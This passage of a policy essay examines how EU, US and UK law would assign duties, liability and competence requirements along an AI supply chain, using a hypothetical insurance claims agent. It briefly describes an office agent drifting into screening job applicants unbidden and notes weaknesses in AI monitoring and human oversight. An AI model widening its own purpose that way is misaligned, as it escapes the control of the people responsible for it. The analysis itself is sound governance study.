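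Suppose B sells its agent for claims only, and after Article 25 takes effect C starts using it to set prices for people applying for health insurance. Because the new purpose is in Annex III, C becomes the provider and takes on the duties in Article 16, even though it has not changed the code. B ceases to be the provider of that system but must cooperate with C. The Omnibus specified that this cooperation includes providing technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The change of provider is close to the handover from a building client to an accountable person, except that B still controls the code and C may be unable to fix the system it is now responsible for.

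B can also opt out of cooperating by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A firm like B seems to have little reason not to put this in its standard terms. C would then have a provider's duties but no right under this rule to the information it needs to perform them. A building client has no such opt-out. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers, including suppliers of models, on the information and help they will give. Schnurr points out that this paragraph contains no opt-out, so it is unclear whether a supplier that has opted out under the first rule must still help if its system becomes a component of a high-risk one.

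Schnurr's paper describes several cases where Article 25 works badly. It is part of a series that CERRE, a Brussels research centre, produced with support from Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and others. These companies would presumably welcome Schnurr's advice to regulators not to read "substantial" too broadly, but the difficult cases are real whether or not one accepts that advice.

In one example, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system with a newer version, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. Whether the modification is substantial depends on what the vendor anticipated in its first assessment. A vendor that drafts that assessment broadly can therefore avoid some later assessments.

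In another example, a hospital uses four systems from different vendors. One estimates the risk of surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise the alarm about ward patients. The first vendor recalibrates its system, as it had declared it would, and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system has not changed, but it was validated on the old scores and may now miss patients who are getting worse. No vendor has made a substantial modification, so nobody becomes the provider of the combination.

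Agents cause a different difficulty because they can take on a high-risk purpose that nobody chose. A company might install a general-purpose agent for office work, and the agent might begin comparing job applicants as a step towards some other goal. Recruitment is a high-risk purpose. Article 25 depends on somebody having changed the purpose, and Schnurr thinks it is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

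Schnurr also finds no direct duty on firms to tell the original provider when they modify a system. A provider with thousands of customers connecting through an API would struggle to find out on its own. In the claims case, B might not learn that C had taken its place.

### How much retraining makes a new model provider

Article 25 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems, and the Act leaves open whether a firm that retrains somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind the courts, the firm becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the retraining used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

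A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose A's model has a trillion parameters (10^12) and A trained it on 50 trillion tokens (5 × 10^13). The total and the threshold are:

- A's training: 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP
- a third of that: 10^26 FLOP

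B then fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains it further, on a billion tokens of policies and old claims:

- B's training: 6 × 10^12 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP

B has used one fifty-thousandth of the computation A used. To cross the threshold, B would have to train on nearly 17 trillion tokens, which is probably more text than any insurer has in its paperwork.

B may not know A's figure, since developers often keep it secret, and may be unable to estimate it. In that case the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24. B is still about 550 times below that. A larger firm that retrained the model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be a provider under the substitute threshold but fall well below the threshold based on A's actual figure, so its legal position would depend on whether A had disclosed that figure. For models without systemic risk,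 the substitute is a third of 10^23 FLOP.

A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the firm also takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission. The reasoning is that the first developer could not have foreseen what so much retraining would do. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the threshold now and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

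Computation is presumably used as the measure because it is easy to count, but it has little to do with most of the changes B makes. B can rewrite the agent's instructions, switch off a filter or allow the agent to make payments without any training. These changes could count only under the rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply until December 2027 and may never apply to claims.

Under the guidelines, any later development by A, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, which begins with the main training run. A therefore keeps its duties through every update, even if it calls the result a new version. If B fine-tunes the model through A's API, so that the weights never leave A's servers, it is less clear who has modified the model. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would point to A.

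### Frontier laws in three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, also uses a computation threshold. As enacted, it applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties are for those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

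*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that legislating early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some power to check it. Ziosi and colleagues, some of whom have since moved to Anthropic and the California emergency office, say the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, confirms that all three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI considers transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

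These laws apply mainly to developers because they are meant to produce evidence about what models can do, and developers have much of that evidence and the expertise. The laws are also aimed at very large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. D's refused claim is far below that threshold. SB 53 places no duties on C, or on B, which in the example used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that would make it a frontier developer.

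This is defensible if catastrophe is the only concern, but it leaves out evidence that A does not have, such as what happened after B gave the model tools and C connected it to real customers. A company that writes its own framework also has more freedom than a dutyholder under the building law, who must meet a standard set by Parliament. The federal accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it does not solve these problems either.

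### Britain: enough law, or too little?

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on new technology, concluded that English private law can deal with most harm from AI without a special liability regime. An AI system has no legal personality, so only the people and companies involved with it can be legally responsible. Contracts will usually determine how firms in a supply chain share the loss. Without a relevant contract, the claimant will usually have to prove negligence.

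The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) expects liability in negligence to differ between users and developers of AI. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and developers of narrow applications may often owe a duty of care. Foundation model developers will generally be less exposed to liability when harm comes from a use that they could not foresee or that others did not test properly.

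According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a law firm's summary, a developer will usually escape liability if a criminal misuses its model, much as a knife manufacturer does, unless the model was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented the misuse. If the AI causes harm by acting autonomously, the Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. That exception could be large for agents, because the Taskforce defines AI partly by its unpredictability.

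D is in quite a good position under this law, because D has a policy with C, and C must pay a valid claim whichever machine refused it. C may then try to recover its costs from B, and B from A, but each recovery depends on a contract that the other side may have written. Someone without a contract is worse off, because they have to prove what a careful firm would have done and what would then have happened. That may be impossible if nobody can explain the AI's output. Liability without fault generally applies only where the AI is part of a physical product. In other cases where nobody was at fault, the Taskforce says, "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

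Two months later, however, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the firms that deploy their systems. Those firms often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also thinks responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent harm, which is much the same idea as Brown's efficacy principle.

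The Taskforce and the committee disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they asked different questions. The Taskforce asked whether judges could decide who pays, and they probably can. The committee asked whether the right firm pays and whether anyone has to act before harm occurs. If contracts are the main way of dividing losses, as the Taskforce expects, the stronger party will often decide who bears them, which is the committee's complaint. The committee was also thinking of people such as workers whom a system has flagged for discipline without good reason. Being able to sue is of little use to them because they may never find out that they have a case.

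British law has one set of role-based duties that covers the whole chain. Data protection law gives duties to whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and the Information Commissioner's Office told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that its remit runs from the training of a model to the app on a phone. Under that law today, C would have duties over D's file but no general duty to make sure that the agent decides claims correctly.

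The government has not promised a statute. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's two-month deadline to answer the committee passed with no commitments. In a speech on 30 November 2026, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British bill. A compact between governments could lead to duties for companies, but it would not by itself assign those duties to particular companies.

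### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs authorisation before it can lawfully drive itself on British roads, and the government can authorise it only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. This company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, may be the vehicle's manufacturer or the developer of the driving software. It must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally for as long as the authorisation lasts, including after a software update.

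The other two roles depend on whether anyone in the vehicle could take over. If someone could, that person is the user-in-charge. While the vehicle is driving itself, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but is still responsible for things like insurance. The vehicle can prompt the user-in-charge to take over, and the immunity ends after a set period. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must watch for problems and respond to them.

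Under an earlier Act of 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so an injured person does not have to work out which company was at fault. The 2024 scheme is not yet complete. In 2025 the government aimed to have it fully in place in the second half of 2027.

If the Act applied to the claims case, B would be the obvious candidate for the self-driving entity and C would be the operator. The employee at C who reviews the agent's refusals would be the user-in-charge, and would not be responsible for a refusal unless the agent had clearly handed over the decision and allowed enough time to make it. The EU sensibly requires C to appoint a competent overseer, but it gives less guidance on what the overseer can fairly be held responsible for when the agent makes hundreds of decisions a day.

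Like a car company that buys its driving software from someone else, B would answer for a component it could not repair. The 2024 Act leaves the car company to deal with that problem. A manufacturer that cannot get enough information and control from its supplier to take responsibility for the whole vehicle should not apply for authorisation, and the vehicle does not drive itself. B needs no such authorisation, so it can sell its agent on whatever terms A offers.

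Vehicles were also easier for Parliament to regulate than general-purpose models would be. An authorisation can limit a vehicle to certain roads and conditions, and the Act measures its safety against that of careful and competent human drivers. A regulator could probably set similar limits for an agent that only handles motor claims, and compare it with competent claims handlers. It could not do this for A's model, which has no single job and so no human profession to compare it with.

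## Naming a person inside the company

Developer A, deployer B and insurer C are companies, so placing a duty on one of them doesn't settle which person there has to act. A "named dutyholder" can be the legal entity, which can pay a fine and outlasts its staff, or a named individual inside it, who can lose a career over a breach. Building law mostly places duties on entities, whereas British financial regulation has placed them on named individuals since 2016.

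### Companies and individuals in building law

Despite the title, the accountable person for a tower is usually a company, a council or a housing association. The building regulations require an organisation acting as principal designer or principal contractor to designate a competent individual to manage that work, but the organisation still holds the duty. A director or manager can also be liable under the Building Safety Act if the company commits an offence with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect, but nobody has to identify that person in advance.

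The government's Building Safety Bill would also have required accountable persons for occupied towers to appoint a building safety manager. CIBSE Journal's *Plans for building safety manager role scrapped* describes the role as a key recommendation of the Hackitt review. The manager would have handled day-to-day safety and worked with residents, according to Designing Buildings' *Building Safety Manager*. A company could have held this post too, if it nominated an individual to direct the work. Ministers removed the relevant clauses in the House of Lords in spring 2022, shortly before the Bill became law.

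Building Engineer's *Building Safety Manager role under threat* gives the official reasons for dropping the post, which were that accountable persons could choose arrangements to suit their buildings and that leaseholders would not have to pay for an unnecessary appointment. The Local Government Association objected that dropping it could save money only if accountable persons employed nobody to do the work, which would defeat the purpose of the law. The objection is slightly too strong, since a landlord with forty towers might share the work among existing staff. But residents lost the one person in the scheme whose name they could have expected to know. B and C would probably also pass the cost of a named individual on to their customers, so an AI statute would face the same complaint about cost.

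### How the Senior Managers regime works

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime is the British system for holding individuals in financial firms to account. It followed the 2008 financial crisis and the scandal over rigged interest rates. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards reported that top bankers had dodged accountability by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". The regime began with banks and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms, so it already covers C.

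The rules list senior jobs, such as chief executive and chief risk officer, for which a firm needs a regulator's approval of the particular person before they take up the job permanently. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for. Banks, insurers and the largest other firms also keep a responsibilities map, which combines these statements with the reporting lines. A supervisor can use the map to check whether any part of the business has nobody responsible for it.

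These documents matter because of a statutory duty of responsibility. A regulator can act against a senior manager if it proves that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for the activities in which the breach occurred;
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

The penalties include fines, public censure and a ban from the industry. Senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail commit a separate criminal offence, which carries up to seven years in prison. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that senior managers must also follow a code of conduct. It requires them to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively and, where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers such as claimant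 D.

Parliament originally put the burden of proof on managers, who would have had to show that they took reasonable steps. The government abandoned this before the regime began. An AI statute would have to reconsider who bears the burden, because A's managers hold nearly all the evidence of what A knew about its model.

One of the regime's few penalties for poor supervision resembles the claims case. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, which a sister company had built and would run. The move went badly wrong, leaving many customers unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. The following April the PRA fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly. He had not obtained enough assurance that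 the supplier was ready. An executive at C who relied only on B's word that the claims agent was accurate would risk a similar penalty. Abarca's fine came five years after the failure, and in that time A would have replaced its model many times.

### What the regime has achieved

There have been too few penalties to measure the regime's effect, and some have little to do with supervision. In 2018, for example, the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for his own conduct in trying to identify a whistleblower. *SM&CR 2.0*, by the law firm BCLP, interprets the FCA's first *Enforcement Watch* bulletin as showing that live investigations into senior managers are a substantial part of the FCA's activity. That is a sign of effort, but investigations can close without action. Penalties might be few because managers have become more careful, or because regulators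 find it hard to prove what a reasonable manager would have done.

Surveys are more favourable. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, most firms reported better behaviour. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation 2025* (2025) records that respondents to an earlier call for evidence valued direct accountability but thought that parts of the regime created unnecessary costs. Regulated firms have reason to praise accountability in front of their regulator, but less reason to invent costs. There is also no similar group of British banks outside the regime to compare them with. The evidence supports the claim that managers pay more attention to their responsibilities, but it does not establish that customers suffer less harm.

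The government is cutting the regime back and aims to halve the burden on firms, according to HSF Kramer. Since April 2026, firms have had up to six months to notify regulators of changes to statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps (Chambers, *Financial services spotlight April SMCR reforms*, 2026). A Bill introduced in May 2026 would go further by letting regulators accept a notification instead of approving some managers in advance, and by letting them decide in their rules whether firms must produce statements of responsibilities at all (Simmons & Simmons, *SMCR+ View*, 2026).

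Six months is tolerable for a bank's organisation chart, but a developer could update its model several times in that period. The regulator's copy of the map might show the wrong person for every update.

### The Treasury Committee, the Mills Review and the promised guidance

The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), a January report by MPs, criticised regulators for waiting to see what AI would do. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers need before they can defend themselves over harm that AI causes. FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England all rejected this description and replied that existing rules already cover AI.

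In July the FCA published a longer study by one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) sets out the review's five levels of autonomy, each named after the human's role. C's claims department could go through all five. A claims handler acting as an operator uses the AI to summarise a file. A collaborator plans and works through the claim with the AI. A consultant receives a recommendation and decides. An approver authorises a refusal that the agent has prepared. An observer watches the results while the agent refuses claims within agreed limits.

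Mills concluded that firms and individuals remain accountable even for model behaviour "outside their direct control". Simmons & Simmons report that no respondent to the review argued for a different accountability model. But Mills found that the regime comes under strain towards the observer end, where the accountable person is probably still clear but has more difficulty exercising control or proving that they did. Some of the strain comes from the speed of change. *FCA long term AI review* (2026), a Burning Cost blog post, reports Mills's observation that the FCA's framework assumes that models rarely change, behave predictably and have identifiable humans answering for them.

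A and B may be outside the regime, because selling software to an insurer does not by itself make a company a financial firm. C's executive could therefore be the only individual in the chain whose name a regulator has, even though A changed the model. Mills recommended that the FCA examine general-purpose models outside its remit and, in the longer term, ask the government for stronger powers over critical suppliers.

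The FCA published the promised guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October and updated it on 1 December. It gives examples of good and poor practice, and governance and accountability is one of its three main subjects, according to a Latham & Watkins briefing in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, reports a warning directly relevant to C's dependence on A and B. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November the FCA reminded firms that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for AI agents.

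In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the October findings shine "little light" on what the regulator expects. Lawyers often want more certainty than a regulator can give about new technology, but managers need some idea of how much checking will protect them. They may find out from enforcement cases. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 firms and that lawyers expected it to act. The figure doesn't show how many senior managers were at fault.

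### AI officers, proposed and actual

The British government's July 2022 plan for regulating AI would have placed accountability and legal liability on "an identified or identifiable legal person", which could be a company or a human being. A company could therefore have complied by putting its own name on the product.

The AI (Regulation) Bill, which the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced in 2023, would require businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to designate an AI officer. Holmes called again for "AI responsible officers across business" in a Lords debate in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Under the Bill, the officer has to "ensure" that the business uses AI safely, ethically and without bias. This is stricter than the duty on senior managers in finance, who have to take reasonable steps, and nobody could truthfully promise to ensure that a frontier model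 is unbiased. The Bill has not become law, and any government that adopted the idea should probably replace that wording.

Giving C a separate AI officer could also make accountability less clear. The head of claims could blame a wrongful refusal on the AI officer, who could reply that decisions on claims were never part of the job. Addleshaw Goddard lists the lack of a prescribed senior manager responsibility for AI among the uncertainties that firms face, but the insurer already has an executive who answers for claims, and that executive should still answer for them when a machine handles them.

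The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, separates ownership of systemic risks from monitoring and assurance. The executives in charge of research or products can own these risks. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, should support and monitor the management of those risks without running the activities that create them. A board committee oversees them all. No regulator has to approve the people who hold these responsibilities.

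Some laboratories had already created posts of this kind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on catastrophic risk, provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2024 version, that officer and the chief executive decide together whether safeguards are sufficient. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024. His appointment gave the post authority, but less independence than the EU code calls for in a monitor. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework relies more on a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, who decide. Both companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them.

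### Attention or scapegoating

The case for naming individuals is largely that people can otherwise treat a task as somebody else's, as the firms at Grenfell did with the panels. A named executive whose career is at stake has a reason to ask who tested the latest update. An engineer who finds a fault knows whom to tell, and if nothing happens, a regulator can ask the executive why. A committee can still advise on the decision, but the executive is responsible for it.

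The main objection to naming a person inside the company is that the company may choose somebody to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A control panel light led the operators to believe that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.

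At C, the person most at risk of this treatment is the claims handler who approves the agent's refusals. A handler who has to approve 300 refusals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. Naming that person would be unfair and would do little for D. The executive who set the quota is a better choice because they could lower it or switch the agent off. Elish's objection is therefore strong against naming the person who works most closely with the agent, but weaker against naming someone senior enough to change how the firm uses it. The objection is strong again if A gives the title to a safety officer whom the chief executive can overrule without leaving a record.

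Defensive paperwork is harder to avoid. A manager who expects to have to prove their diligence years later will keep minutes, ask for sign-offs and commission reports that nobody reads. Regulators need some of this as evidence, but the complaints about cost in finance suggest that firms produce much more than is useful. The burden would be heaviest for B if B is small. In the June debate, Lord Young of Acton argued similarly that AI regulation in general would favour incumbents that can afford compliance departments. A statute could limit the problem by requiring B to provide only one named executive and a short statement, not a full responsibilities map.

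Naming an individual should also never release the company from liability. In finance, the firm remains liable for its breach, and the manager's liability is additional. Without that rule, the company could save money by hiring a well-paid executive to take the blame.

### The posts at A, B and C

Each firm should name the most junior executive who can stop the relevant activity without anyone else's permission. Someone more junior would be held responsible for something they couldn't control, while a chief executive at a large firm may be too remote to know what an update changed. If nobody below the chief executive can stop a release at A, A should name the chief executive.

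| Firm | Post to name | Power the post needs | Reasonable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The executive who approves model releases | Delay, restrict or withdraw an update | Commission tests suited to the model's known uses; act on bad results; see that B hears about important changes and known faults |
| B | The head of the claims product, or the chief executive of a small firm | Suspend the agent or refuse to sell it for a particular use | Test the agent on realistic claims when A changes the model; question A's assurances; pass warnings to C |
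| C | The executive responsible for claims | Switch off the agent and return the work to staff | Limit which claims it decides; give reviewers enough time; watch for changes in refusals; correct wrong decisions |

C's executive could make "reasonable steps" measurable by having staff carefully re-examine a random sample of refusals. Suppose the agent refuses several thousand claims a week and 3% of the refusals are wrong. If staff re-examine 50 refusals and recognise every mistake, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. With 100 refusals it rises to about 95%. An executive who ordered the larger sample and acted on the results would have a much better defence than one who made staff approve every refusal at 96 seconds each.

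The standard should also depend on what each person could have known. If A changed the model without warning, B's executive would have a defence for the first few days, but not after C had reported a jump in refusals. A's executive could be expected to know that the update had made the model worse at applying exclusions in long documents, if A's own tests had shown it, but not to know the terms of D's policy. If all three executives took the steps in the table and the agent still wrongly refused D's claim, none of them should face a penalty, though C would still have to pay the claim.

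## Proving that a dutyholder is competent

Studio E, the architect for the Grenfell refurbishment, had never overclad a high-rise building. The current regulations forbid a firm from accepting design work it isn't competent to do, and require the client to check. An AI statute could borrow both rules in a few lines. It would be much harder to define what makes a company competent to release, adapt or supervise a frontier model, and to find somebody able to test that competence.

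### What the building regulations require

The competence rules have been part of *The Building Regulations 2010* since October 2023. An individual must have the "skills, knowledge, experience and behaviours" to do the work in line with building regulations. A company must have "organisational capability", meaning the policies, procedures, systems and resources to ensure that its staff meet the individual standard and its trainees are supervised. A company with good procedures but unqualified staff would therefore not meet the requirement. Trainees may work under supervision but may not be appointed as principal designer or principal contractor.

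The necessary behaviours in *The Building Regulations 2010* include cooperating with others, asking for help when needed, and refusing work that breaks the rules or is beyond one's own skills, knowledge or experience.

Anyone hiring a firm for building or design work must first take all reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that it is competent. For example, the client checks the principal contractor, which in turn checks the cladding subcontractor. For a higher-risk building, whoever is hiring must also ask about any "serious sanction" in the previous five years. *The Building Regulations 2010* define the term to include stop notices, convictions under safety laws and a public inquiry's finding that the firm's action or inaction led to deaths. A firm that the Grenfell Inquiry blamed in those terms in September 2024 would have to disclose the finding until September 2029. If a firm stops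 being competent partway through a job, perhaps because its only fire specialist has left, it must tell whoever hired it.

Before work starts on a higher-risk building, *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* require the client to send the regulator a signed competence declaration. In it, the client states that it has considered the past conduct of the principal designer and principal contractor and, having taken all reasonable steps, is satisfied that both are competent. For anyone else already appointed, the client only has to state that whoever appointed them says they considered past misconduct. The regulator therefore gets only second-hand assurance about the record of a specialist like Harley, which installed the Grenfell cladding.

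### From legal words to a test

"Skills, knowledge, experience and behaviours" are hard to assess without a standard to measure them against. CITB, the construction industry's training board, quotes Hackitt's finding that the industry's approach to competence was "fragmented", with different frameworks even within one discipline. An industry group responded with recommendations called *Setting the bar*, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) turned into published specifications. BSI's *PAS 8672* (2022) covers individual principal contractors, PAS 8671 covers principal designers and PAS 8673 covers those who manage safety in residential buildings. PAS 8673 remained in place after ministers dropped the statutory post of building safety manager.

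Designing Buildings' *PAS 8672 Framework for competence of Principal Contractors* lists four areas in which PAS 8671 sets thresholds for a principal designer: behaviour, knowledge of the legal framework, management of design compliance, and technical knowledge. A client can ask for evidence in each area. The law firm Wedlake Bell explains that bigger and more complex projects need greater competence. According to The Construction Index's *Building safety agenda spawns competency spec docs*, PAS 8672 adds requirements for higher-risk buildings and has a heading for the limits of a person's competence.

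It is harder to find people who meet these standards, or who can judge whether others do. Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* reproduces a June 2026 debate in which a member of the House of Lords connected the regulator's delays to a broad shortage of building and fire inspectors. Fix Radio's *NFRC backs Lords report on Building Safety Regulator delays* reports that the roofing trade body NFRC complains of skills shortages and inconsistent expectations about competency. The complaint is plausible, though trade bodies often want lighter requirements. A client who doesn't know how much evidence an assessor wants may hire a competent firm and still fail to prove its competence.

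Insurers have the same difficulty. In Zurich's *Bite off what you can chew and keep chewing*, the insurer's head of professional indemnity describes the principal designer role as a fundamental expansion of accountability, and says that underwriters find it hard to judge how competent a firm really is. *Professional Indemnity Insurance Guidance*, from the architects' regulator ARB, reports higher premiums and widespread exclusions for cladding and fire safety. An architect with such an exclusion could meet every competence standard and still have no cover for the mistakes that the standards are meant to prevent. ARB's survey of architects in May 2020 suggested no significant market failure, but it predates the new roles.

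### What A, B and C would have to prove

The building standards start from the tasks in a role. In the claims-handling case, a checker could ask developer A, deployer B and insurer C for the following evidence.

| Firm | Task | Evidence a checker could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Evaluate the model | Past predictions about its models, compared with what happened after release |
| A | Build and maintain safeguards | Results of outsiders' attempts to get round them |
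| A | Decide on releases | Records of updates that A delayed or restricted after bad results |
| B | Integrate the model into the agent | A demonstration that B can cut off each tool the agent uses |
| B | Test the agent in context | Results on old claims with known answers, repeated whenever A changes the model |
| C | Oversee decisions | The share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch at normal speed |
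| C | Know when to stop the agent | Written limits, and a drill in which staff take the work back |

If AI law followed building law, the customer would check the supplier. C could check B reasonably well by testing B's agent on a thousand old claims. B would struggle to check A, because it sees only what A publishes. Building law gives some checks to the regulator instead. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building inspector competence framework (BICoF)* explains that the regulator registers building inspectors who meet its criteria. Likewise, a regulator, or an assessor it trusts, would probably have to check A, much as financial regulators approve senior managers.

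### Literacy, oversight and an assurance profession

The EU AI Act originally required firms in the positions of B and C to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, weakened this to a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Firms do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every kind of firm and burdened smaller ones. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new version an obligation of means, which requires effort but not a result. The duty covers the claims agent even if the agent is not high-risk. C could presumably meet it by running a suitable training course, without finding out whether the people who took it can recognise a wrong refusal.

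For high-risk systems, the Act also requires competent human oversight. A guide for hospitals, *The EU AI Act*, explains that overseers need the authority and technical means to adapt or switch off the system. They should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. The Omnibus delayed these provisions to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms, but otherwise left them as they were, though it allows the European Commission to limit the design requirements for oversight in some products if product law already gives equal protection. The Act has no equivalent of PAS 8671 from which C could learn what a competent overseer must be able to do.

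The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a firm uses to govern its AI. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for the bodies that certify firms against it. A certificate would be useful evidence of organisational capability, since it could show that A has a proper procedure for deciding on releases. It would be weaker evidence that the people following the procedure understand the test results.

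The UK government also wants to create a profession of people who check AI systems for others. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees. Certifications of competence exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any, and their quality is hard to establish. The government concluded that it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately.

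Instead, in June 2026, the government launched a consortium to run for an initial year under BCS, the professional body for computing. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists its tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills and competencies framework, and a study of the information that assurance firms need from their clients. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* describes these as building blocks for a later certification scheme. BSI, which published the building standards, is a member, so an AI version of PAS 8671 is quite possible, but clients have nothing to test anyone's competence against yet.

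### Methods that nobody has settled

A fire engineer can look up how a material performed in a standard test, apply a design code and show a professional qualification. The manufacturers at Grenfell manipulated their tests, so settled methods don't guarantee honest results, but an independent laboratory can check those results by testing another panel. Neither A nor anyone checking A has a standard test that predicts how A's model will behave on D's claim.

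The government's roadmap accepts that technical standards for AI are still developing, and warns that certifying assurance processes could imply a consensus that doesn't exist. An examination for model evaluators could test whether candidates know the current methods, but not whether those methods work.

Much of the expertise is also inside companies like A. The roadmap predicts that new testing methods will need help from AI developers, and reports that firms may refuse to share information with assurance providers for commercial reasons. Outsiders can reach a different view when they see more information. Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker to METR, an evaluation group, after it saw material withheld from the public version of the company's risk report. A regulator could recruit A's former staff, but their knowledge would go out of date unless A kept supplying information. Competence rules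 for A would need to include a right of access to its information.

### How well people supervise AI

It is easier to test whether C's staff can notice a wrong answer, and the results so far are not encouraging. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each do six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the checks but contained a defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

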